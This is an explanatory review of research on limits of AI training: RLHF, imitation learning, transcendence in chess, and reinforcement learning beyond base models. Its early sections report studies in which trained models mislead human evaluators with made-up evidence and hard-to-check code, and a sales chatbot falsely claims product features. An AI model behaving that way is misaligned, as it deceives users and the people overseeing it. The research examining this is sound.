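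They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each output, and earned more for correct judgments.

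| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its reading answers less accurately than chance.

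If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the rater either accepts or rejects each one, then Lang and colleagues' overestimation error is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted. When accuracy stays roughly constant, a rise in both approval and accepted errors counts as deceptive inflation relative to the original model.

After RLHF, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

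Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators much less. This comparison is useful because it changes the reward but keeps the reinforcement learning. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators, though, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

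### Stories cut to 482 tokens

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment, but they began to have doubts about it because of its code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post in the ICLR Blogposts series, describes what they found.

During reinforcement learning, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but could not check the argument against the story.

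The starting checkpoint also had an odd habit of answering "B" 88.5% of the time. In the reruns of the original experiment, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known about this.

These problems make the flat accuracy on the reading task much less surprising. A model that correctly answered the 12–14% of questions it had enough information for, and guessed on the rest, would score only about 57%. However, accuracy did improve when Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward. If that run used the same shortened stories, accuracy had at least a little room to improve, and it did not improve under the ordinary reward.

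Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take much longer inputs, and had the language model give its reasons before its answer. Reward and true accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) They report that accuracy in the original experiment had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

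They repaired only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's wrong answers would also have become more persuasive. Accuracy and the share of errors that raters accept can rise together, as in the invented numbers at the start of this section. In the programming setting, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't retrain the model without it.

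They also ran an ablation that weakens their explanation. They kept Llama 3.1 and the other changes but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. If the missing text alone had caused the original reward hacking, it should have come back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but there was no reward hacking, which they defined as reward going up while accuracy goes down. In their summary, they still attribute the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text. The new model or the new answer format must have mattered as well, and they didn't test those separately.

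Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rises without a matching rise in accuracy, which doesn't require accuracy to fall. If reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, the result would fit their claim quite well.

### Was the missing information the point?

Wen replied that the reward model's limited information was deliberate. Real people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, and the experiment was meant to reproduce that. Earlier studies of debate between AI models had also used judges who couldn't read the whole text. Wen defended the shortened stories by saying that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

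Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier studies had other help in working out which argument was correct. They also complain that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. That is a little unfair, because an appendix table lists the inputs of the task-specific reward model, and the story isn't among them. But a reader could easily miss this, and the table doesn't show that the language model saw only a fragment.

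Wen's reply defends the blind reward model well, because the argument is about raters who can't check the answer. It defends the shortened stories less well, because the worry is about a model that could give the right answer but gets at least as much reward for being convincing. Lang and colleagues' agent sees everything and only the rater's view is limited, whereas Wen's model usually couldn't find the right answer either. Neither team ran a fair test, which would give the model the full story and the reward model only an excerpt.

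The reply also narrows the claim. Wen and colleagues had presented their result as emerging from standard, innocuous practice. If they intended the reward model to have no access to the evidence, the experiment shows what can happen under that design, but not that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. A developer can also change what the reward model receives.

The human measurements are still valid. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they had the text in front of them. The reading results are now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is better evidence, though a question about truncation remains open.

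None of this affects Lang and colleagues' theorem, which is about raters who can't see what matters. The repaired experiment gave the reward model the story, which removed the condition the theorem depends on. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they cite production systems trained on user feedback as cases where this has happened.

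### Judging after the outcome

If raters misjudge because they lack information, one remedy is to give them that information before they rate. A shopper who has just talked to a sales chatbot usually rates it on how they expect the purchase to turn out, so the chatbot can improve its rating by making the shopper too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a language model acting as a "world model" simulates what the user would do and what would follow, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing the simulated outcome.

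Their theorem concerns how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. It compares an evaluator who sees N steps of consequences with an ideal one who sees them all. Both choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the difference in total reward on which they base their choices can disagree by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The choices can therefore come as close to the ideal as one likes, provided that the outcomes shown are accurate.

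Simulated outcomes can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less harm than a misled rater, because the simulation doesn't use what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by misrepresenting a product. But if the world model wrongly predicts that a television will satisfy its buyer, training still rewards the chatbot for steering people towards that television.

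In the main experiment, a chatbot could see the features of three products but the customer couldn't. The customer needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, the judge and the world model.

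The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B trained with PPO, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. The third row suggests that the method can work even with a fairly weak world model, at least for a question as simple as whether a television has 8K resolution. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

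Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
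| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate satisfaction ratings for the chatbot that misled them and the more truthful one were statistically indistinguishable, so training on those ratings would have favored the more truthful one very little, if at all.

This is better evidence than the reading experiment for the argument about uncheckable answers, because the chatbot had the product information and could have told the truth. But the training feedback came from an AI judge, and people evaluated only the finished models. In a small check of how well the judge stood in for people, its preferences matched the human majority in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

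The simulated ratings also offer evidence on whether it helps to instruct raters to penalize false claims. The prompt for rating satisfaction told the AI judge to give the lowest score to a chatbot that provided "misleading or incorrect information". The chatbot trained on immediate feedback still received mostly fives, because the judge couldn't tell which claims were false. The researchers used this prompt to measure satisfaction, but the training comparisons only asked which store's service was more satisfactory, so they didn't test the effect of training under the stricter instruction.

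Hindsight can also leave things hidden, because in most of the experiments the customer learned only about the product they had bought. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two suitable models cost $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with a fuller version of hindsight that reveals the other products, which would have shown the customer the cheaper dishwasher.

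## Does imitation cap performance at the level of the demonstrators?

In imitation, a model learns from recorded human output, without raters scoring its answers. Text prediction and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation in this sense. The structural argument is that a model trained to reproduce what people do can't do better than those people. A more pessimistic version holds that the model should do worse than the people it copies, because small mistakes add up over a long answer.

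### Where the ceiling comes from

Suppose that several experts have answered many questions and a model learns from their answers. Write f̄(y|x) for the share of the recorded answers to question x that are y. The cross-entropy loss of a model f then has two parts:

loss = entropy of f̄ + KL(f̄ ‖ f)

The entropy depends only on how varied the recorded answers are, so training can lower only the KL divergence. At the optimum the divergence is zero, and the model gives each answer exactly as often as the experts did. The same holds for language models, which write one token at a time, because a model that gets every next-token probability right also gets the probability of every whole text right.

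Now give each answer a score. If k experts each contributed equally to every question, the model's expected score is the plain average of theirs:

model's score = (score of expert 1 + … + score of expert k) / k

The model's accuracy is the average of the experts' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the best expert. If three experts are right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. This ceiling is lower than people usually suppose, because the model does worse than the best expert unless all the experts are equally good. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Transcendence*, and call the opposite case, in which a model outperforms every expert who produced its data, "transcendence".

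The proof is correct, but it assumes more than perfect training on unlimited data. The model must sample its answers from the probabilities it has learned. The data must cover the test questions. The experts must behave like a single average demonstrator, with each equally likely to have answered any given question. If any of these assumptions fails, the model may be able to beat its experts.

### Why an imitator might do worse than its experts

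The best-known version of the gloomier argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that there is no way back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1% and n is 1,000, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.004%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and every 700 when e is 0.1%. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models, which write one token after another, are "doomed".

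The compounding-error argument and the ceiling argument can't both apply to the same model. A perfect imitator would produce whole texts with the same distribution as human texts, so its long answers would be exactly as reliable as people's. Errors can compound beyond the human level only in an imperfect imitator, and the ceiling theorem assumes a perfect one.

Robotics researchers, who call imitation from recordings "behaviour cloning", had studied the problem long before chatbots. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the gap between the imitator and the expert can grow with the square of the length of the task. For example, a driving program might learn from recordings of a good driver, who rarely drifts towards the edge of the road. Once the program drifts there, the recordings hardly cover its situation, so it is likely to make another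 mistake.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If the program makes an error with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses that step and every later one. With ε at 0.1%, it loses an average of 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and 18.8 steps of a 200-step task. If it recovered from each error immediately, it would lose an average of only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

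The same thing can happen in sequence prediction. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which a model predicts each item correctly with probability 1 − ε when given the correct previous item. When the model has to use its own previous output, one error makes every later item wrong until another error happens to reverse it. With ε at 1%, the paper's formula gives about 475 wrong items in a sequence of 1,000, compared with 10 if the model were always given the correct previous item.

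Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator attempts the task, the expert notes what they would have done in each situation the imitator reached, and the imitator trains on these notes together with the original recordings. This process repeats, so the training data come to include examples of how to recover from the imitator's mistakes. Under their assumptions, the extra loss grows only in proportion to T × ε × u, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator actually meets, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. DAgger still imitates the same expert, so the quadratic growth came from which situations the demonstrations covered, and a developer can change that.

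### Longer tasks without a wider gap

Even without an expert on call, the gap need not grow as the older bounds suggest. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that language models use. Earlier analyses had typically counted the share of steps on which the imitator chose a different action. The logarithmic loss, added up over all the steps, is the negative log-probability of the whole recorded sequence, so lowering it pushes the imitator to get complete sequences right. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that, up to a constant,

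gap to the expert ≤ R × log(number of candidate policies) / number of demonstrations

where R is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task doesn't appear. If a task earns one point for success at the end, a longer version of it needs no more demonstrations. If every step can earn a point, R rises with the length and so does the gap, but only linearly.

In LeCun's formula, the error per step, e, can fall as n grows, because a longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from. If e is 0.1/n, for example, (1 − e)ⁿ is about 90% at any length.

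The theorem requires that one of the candidate policies match the expert and that the imitator use the same policy at every step. With a separate policy for each step, an extra factor of the length returns, which is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* could prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so it meets the second condition. But the bound above applies to an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a human writer may continue the same sentence in many ways. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random and earns reward at every step, unless it's possible to recover from mistakes.

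In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the imitator and the expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task got longer. Small transformers generating text also performed about equally well at different lengths, though the pattern was less clear.

### Independent errors and no recovery

LeCun's formula gives every token the same chance of being wrong, but most tokens in an answer are easy, such as those that finish a word, close a bracket or repeat a name. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens have a 1% chance of being wrong and the others have none, the answer is correct 82% of the time.

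The argument also treats errors as independent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun called this "a very strong assumption". The assumption does fail, but at first this makes things worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. In each turn, the model was given a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first addition right almost every time. Yet when Qwen3-32B, the best of the group in this test, had to answer directly, it had a less than even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

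To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted an addition as correct if the model added the right number to its running total, even if that total was already wrong. Still, the more errors a model saw in its own history, the more often it got the next addition wrong. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text has learned that a record full of mistakes usually continues with more mistakes, which would mean that it fails because it imitates too faithfully.

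Earlier mistakes did not lower accuracy in Qwen3 models that write out their thinking before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that don't think first, removing old turns from the context reduced the problem, while telling the models to check their answers fixed it only partly. A separate test measured the longest sum each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about 0.01% per step. But these models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what imitation alone can achieve.

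The formula LeCun used to argue that long answers are hopeless also implies that small improvements in the success rate per step make much longer answers possible. Under its assumptions, a model with a success rate of p per step has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from about 70 steps to about 700.

The assumption that an error is permanent matters most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once it has gone wrong, a 20% chance at each step of getting back on track. The probability that it is on track levels off at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the answer gets. Recovery helps when only the end of the answer counts, as in a calculation where the model notices a slip and redoes a line, but not when every token has to be right and the model can't delete anything. Miranda proposes fitting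 both formulas to the success rates of a model working with a program that checks each step of a proof, but reports no results.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that language models reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but often leave the identical error alone in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could already correct the error but needed a prompt to do so. This may be partly because models learn from finished human text, from which writers have usually deleted their mistakes.

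LeCun made another argument in the interview that doesn't depend on the formula. Developers can train a model on the questions that most people ask, but there are so many possible prompts that nearly all lie outside the training data. This is an argument that e is high for unusual prompts, which researchers can test by measuring it.

### Letting the experts vote

A developer can avoid the ceiling without retraining by changing how the model's answers are sampled, usually through the temperature τ. Dividing the model's raw scores by τ before converting them to probabilities has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the model gives answers in the proportions it has learned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely answers, and at τ = 0 the model always gives the most likely one.

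If experts are right 40% of the time on every question and their errors are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, each wrong answer has a probability of 5%. A perfect imitator that samples at temperature τ = 1 is also right 40% of the time. At τ = 0 it always gives the most common answer, which is the right one, so it is right 100% of the time. If all the errors fall on a single wrong answer instead, that answer has a probability of 60%, and the imitator is never right at τ = 0.

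| Temperature | Errors spread over twelve answers | All errors on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The experts have the same skill in both columns, but they make the same mistakes in only one. Choosing the most likely answer amounts to taking a vote among the experts, and the right answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

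The 40% also has to hold for each question separately. If every expert knows the answers to the same 40% of the questions and nobody knows the rest, a vote gets at most 40% right, apart from lucky guesses.

Zhang and colleagues prove that some low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the model's most likely answer beats the best expert. This can happen even with one demonstrator. If an expert knows every right answer but picks at random some of the time, the right answer is still the most common in the data. A low temperature then removes the random errors, but it can't remove mistakes the expert makes consistently.

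### Chess players with a rating cap

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the chess website Lichess. They made three datasets, excluding games with players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models saw only the moves and the result as text, with no board, rules or player ratings. To rate each model, they had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

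| Highest player rating in the data | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450–1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no higher than the cap |

The models trained on the two weaker groups beat every player in their data, but only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The gain is large for the weakest group. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1450 should take about 93% of the points against a player rated 1000.

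The improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

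Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety in the players' moves. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied most in the 1000 dataset, less in the 1300 dataset, and least in the 1500 dataset. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The mistakes that stronger players still make may be the same from player to player.

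This is plausible, but three datasets are few, and most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the researchers couldn't measure variety there. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. That would also explain why the two successful models reached nearly the same rating although their caps were 300 points apart. Training larger networks on the same games would help to separate these explanations.

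The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never outperform its demonstrators, but Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the result is limited. The model played the kinds of good moves its demonstrators had already played, only more consistently. The researchers say they have no evidence that a low temperature produces new abstract reasoning or solutions that a human expert couldn't find.

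### Denoising, selection and generalization

Three of the same researchers and Natalie Abreu looked for other ways a model could outperform its demonstrators. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three and tests each on invented facts. The researchers took a network of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could know the answers in advance, and created simulated experts who each knew part of the network. They then turned the experts' knowledge into short paragraphs and trained the models on them.

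**Denoising** is the vote described above. It requires that the experts answer the same questions and make independent errors. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random wrong belief about each of the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's. The number of experts matters because a vote can't find an answer that nobody gave. With five experts who each know 20%, the chance that none of them knows a given fact is 33%. With 100 experts, about 20 give the right answer and the rest are spread across different wrong answers.

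**Selection** can let a model outperform its demonstrators even when people who don't know a subject share the same misconception, but it requires people to write more about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a doctor might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If each writes half the texts in both fields, a model trained on those texts and sampled at temperature 1 also scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the texts in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If each instead writes 80% of the texts in the other's field, it scores 42%.

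The ceiling proof doesn't cover this case, because the experts are no longer equally likely to have answered every question. The model is still a perfect imitator of the data, and no one has lowered the temperature. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that has to hold if the model is to beat both:

average over test questions of (score of a − score of b) × (share written by a − share written by b) > 0

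For the model to outperform the better expert, whoever is better at a question must, on balance, have written more of the text about it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is at least nearly as good as the other in every field and far better in some, the weaker expert's text can still lower the model's performance below the better expert's.

In the experiment, each expert was reliable in some parts of the network and unreliable elsewhere. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall, models trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, and they did better the more strictly the experts kept to their own subjects. The settings tested were favourable, though. Even at the loosest one, an expert who had everything wrong in some area left out 80% of what they could have written about it, and people on the internet may leave out less.

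**Generalization** concerns questions that no expert can answer. If one expert knows only who wrote a certain book and another knows only where that writer was born, neither can say where the book's author was born. The data contain no answers to such questions, so the lowest possible loss on the data doesn't determine what the model will say. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to combine facts if it tends towards simple solutions and the training data contain so many combined facts that a general rule is simpler than memorizing them all.

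The researchers trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each of which an individual expert knew. It then answered 34% of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a shortcut that guesses from how often names occur. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so the difficulty was in combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined examples, and varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, such as the author's name, before answering, it got more than 60% right. The researchers point out that writing down this step turns generalization into selection, because each half is then a question that some expert could answer.

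These small experiments on artificial facts show what can happen under conditions the researchers built in. But an ordinary chatbot can already discuss more subjects, from cryptography to contract law, than any one of the people who wrote its training text, and selection is a natural explanation for this. None of the three covers discovering a skill that nobody in the data has even in part, which Abreu and colleagues leave for future work.

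### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised another objection to the ceiling. He argued that the training objective, predicting what people write, can demand more intelligence than writing it did. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who made it chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads the line from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest. No known method of factoring is practical on an ordinary computer when the primes are large.

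Yudkowsky gave other examples. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how the experiment turned out, and a news story depends on what happened that day. An essay may have taken days to write, but the model has to predict each word in one pass through the network. Human mistakes also make the task harder, because predicting exactly which mistake someone will make requires understanding both the subject and the person.

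The prime number example exposes a gap in the ceiling argument, because the person who wrote the list knew the primes before writing down their product. The argument is about experts who answer the same questions as the model from the same information. A model that predicted such lists perfectly could factor numbers when given only the product, which the writer may have been unable to do. The ceiling is therefore the performance of people with everything they knew when they wrote, which can be far above what anyone could do with only the text so far.

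Yudkowsky also wrote that it is a mathematical truth that the models' task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they came to think as humans do. Many readers who agreed that the prediction task isn't capped at human ability rejected the inference from its difficulty to how the models would think. One of them pointed out that the human brain also learns partly by predicting what it will see and hear, and that this task has no upper limit either. Predicting a particle detector's readings perfectly would require a complete theory of physics. People also try to predict lottery numbers, and the difficulty of doing so reveals little about their abilities.

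A hard objective therefore doesn't show what a trained model will learn. Another commenter compared the objective to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player can see the opponent's next move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games hasn't learned to do that. A model with limited data and computing power lowers its loss wherever that takes the least of them, and factoring large numbers would take a lot of computation to improve predictions on a few web pages. Yudkowsky described the optimum, and the critics asked how close training gets to it.

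Yudkowsky replied that *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* was answering a narrower argument, that models can't become smarter than the people whose text they imitate. Later reviews of the post divided along the same line. One criticized it for shifting between a modest claim and a bold one. Others defended it by arguing that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model passes human level, which is all the post needs to answer the narrower argument. The modest claim does refute the idea that the loss stops rewarding improvement at human level. It doesn't establish that any particular model will pass that level, and the bold claim about how models think needs evidence from the models themselves.

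A further reply is that a model can predict better than a human without acting better than one. It may need to understand chess well to predict a weak player's blunders, but it still blunders when it samples a move for that player. Yudkowsky himself compared this to an actress who can play someone less clever than herself. Her extra ability doesn't show in the performance. One reader expected that a much larger model trained on every human chess game would play like the world champion Magnus Carlsen and lose badly to Stockfish, because its objective is to predict people's moves and not to win.

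One reply is that text often gives the outcome before the events. If the training data list the winner before the moves, a prompt stating that White won should lead the model to produce better moves for White. This is right about the direction of the effect, but one such prompt may change the moves only slightly. Suppose that 90% of players choose a move that wins half the time, and 10% choose a better one that wins 60% of the time. Players chose the better move in only about 12% of the games they won. Human players can also beat weaker opponents without playing well, so a prompt stating that White won doesn't specify strong play.

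Whether prediction turns into useful skill also depends on how the model reasons. The commenter who proposed the encrypted game asked whether a model reasons well in order to predict what a person would write, or by reproducing the steps a person would write. One could test this by comparing the model's forecasts of a news event with the conclusions it reaches when it imitates a person reasoning about that event. If the imitated reasoning does better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human methods. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, performance rose from 34% to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. This is slight evidence for copying, though the experiment used invented facts and a model with only a billion parameters.

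By 2024, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post considered the question academic, because developers no longer trained their models only to predict human text. The models that proved new theorems in 2026 were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their successes are weak evidence about what they could have done through imitation alone.

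## Can reinforcement learning go beyond the imitated base model?

Reinforcement learning seems to offer a way past the limits of imitation, because when a program checks the answers, nobody has to show the model how to reach them. A second ceiling argument is that the base model still sets the limit. The model learns only from answers it writes itself, and at the start these are the base model's answers. The conclusion is that training makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent but adds no new ones.

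### Never produced, or hardly ever

Taken strictly, the argument that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model doesn't rule out any answer. The formula for the optimum seems to support the argument, because an answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible token some probability, and therefore every finite text as well, unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens. The base model then already "contains" every proof that anyone will ever write, but so does a program that picks tokens at random.

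A practical version of the argument remains, because solutions too rare to come up in training can never earn a reward. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment in which the model went through its training problems 20 times and made eight attempts at each problem every time, or 160 attempts per problem. If its success rate on a problem stayed at 2%, it would have a 96% chance of at least one success to learn from. If the rate stayed at one in a million, the chance would be 0.016%.

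This version assumes that the success rate on a hard problem stays the same while the model trains on easier ones.

### Counting a problem as solved after 256 tries

Researchers usually test the argument with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that succeeds in 2% of tries on a problem has a pass@256 of about 99% on it. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at large k measures how many problems the model can solve at least once in k tries.

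Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single try while lowering the share of problems it solves when given many tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on each try. After training, it has a 90% chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its single-try accuracy has risen from 5% to 72%, but with 32 or more tries per problem, the base model solves more of the set on average.

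In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. In nearly all comparisons, the trained versions did better with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On 30 problems from a 2024 American maths competition (AIME24), two strong trained models started nearly 30% ahead but eventually fell behind. Models trained on programming and on visual maths problems showed the same pattern.

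The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which its starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning ability of current trained models is bounded by that of their base models.

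Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. Excluding one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

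The pattern is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries (96.4–97.4%, against 96.2%). On a harder set, the result depended on how long training lasted. The table shows the GRPO-trained model's scores on 821 held-out problems from that set.

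| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the drop in pass@256 came later. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of 8, raised pass@k slightly at large k.

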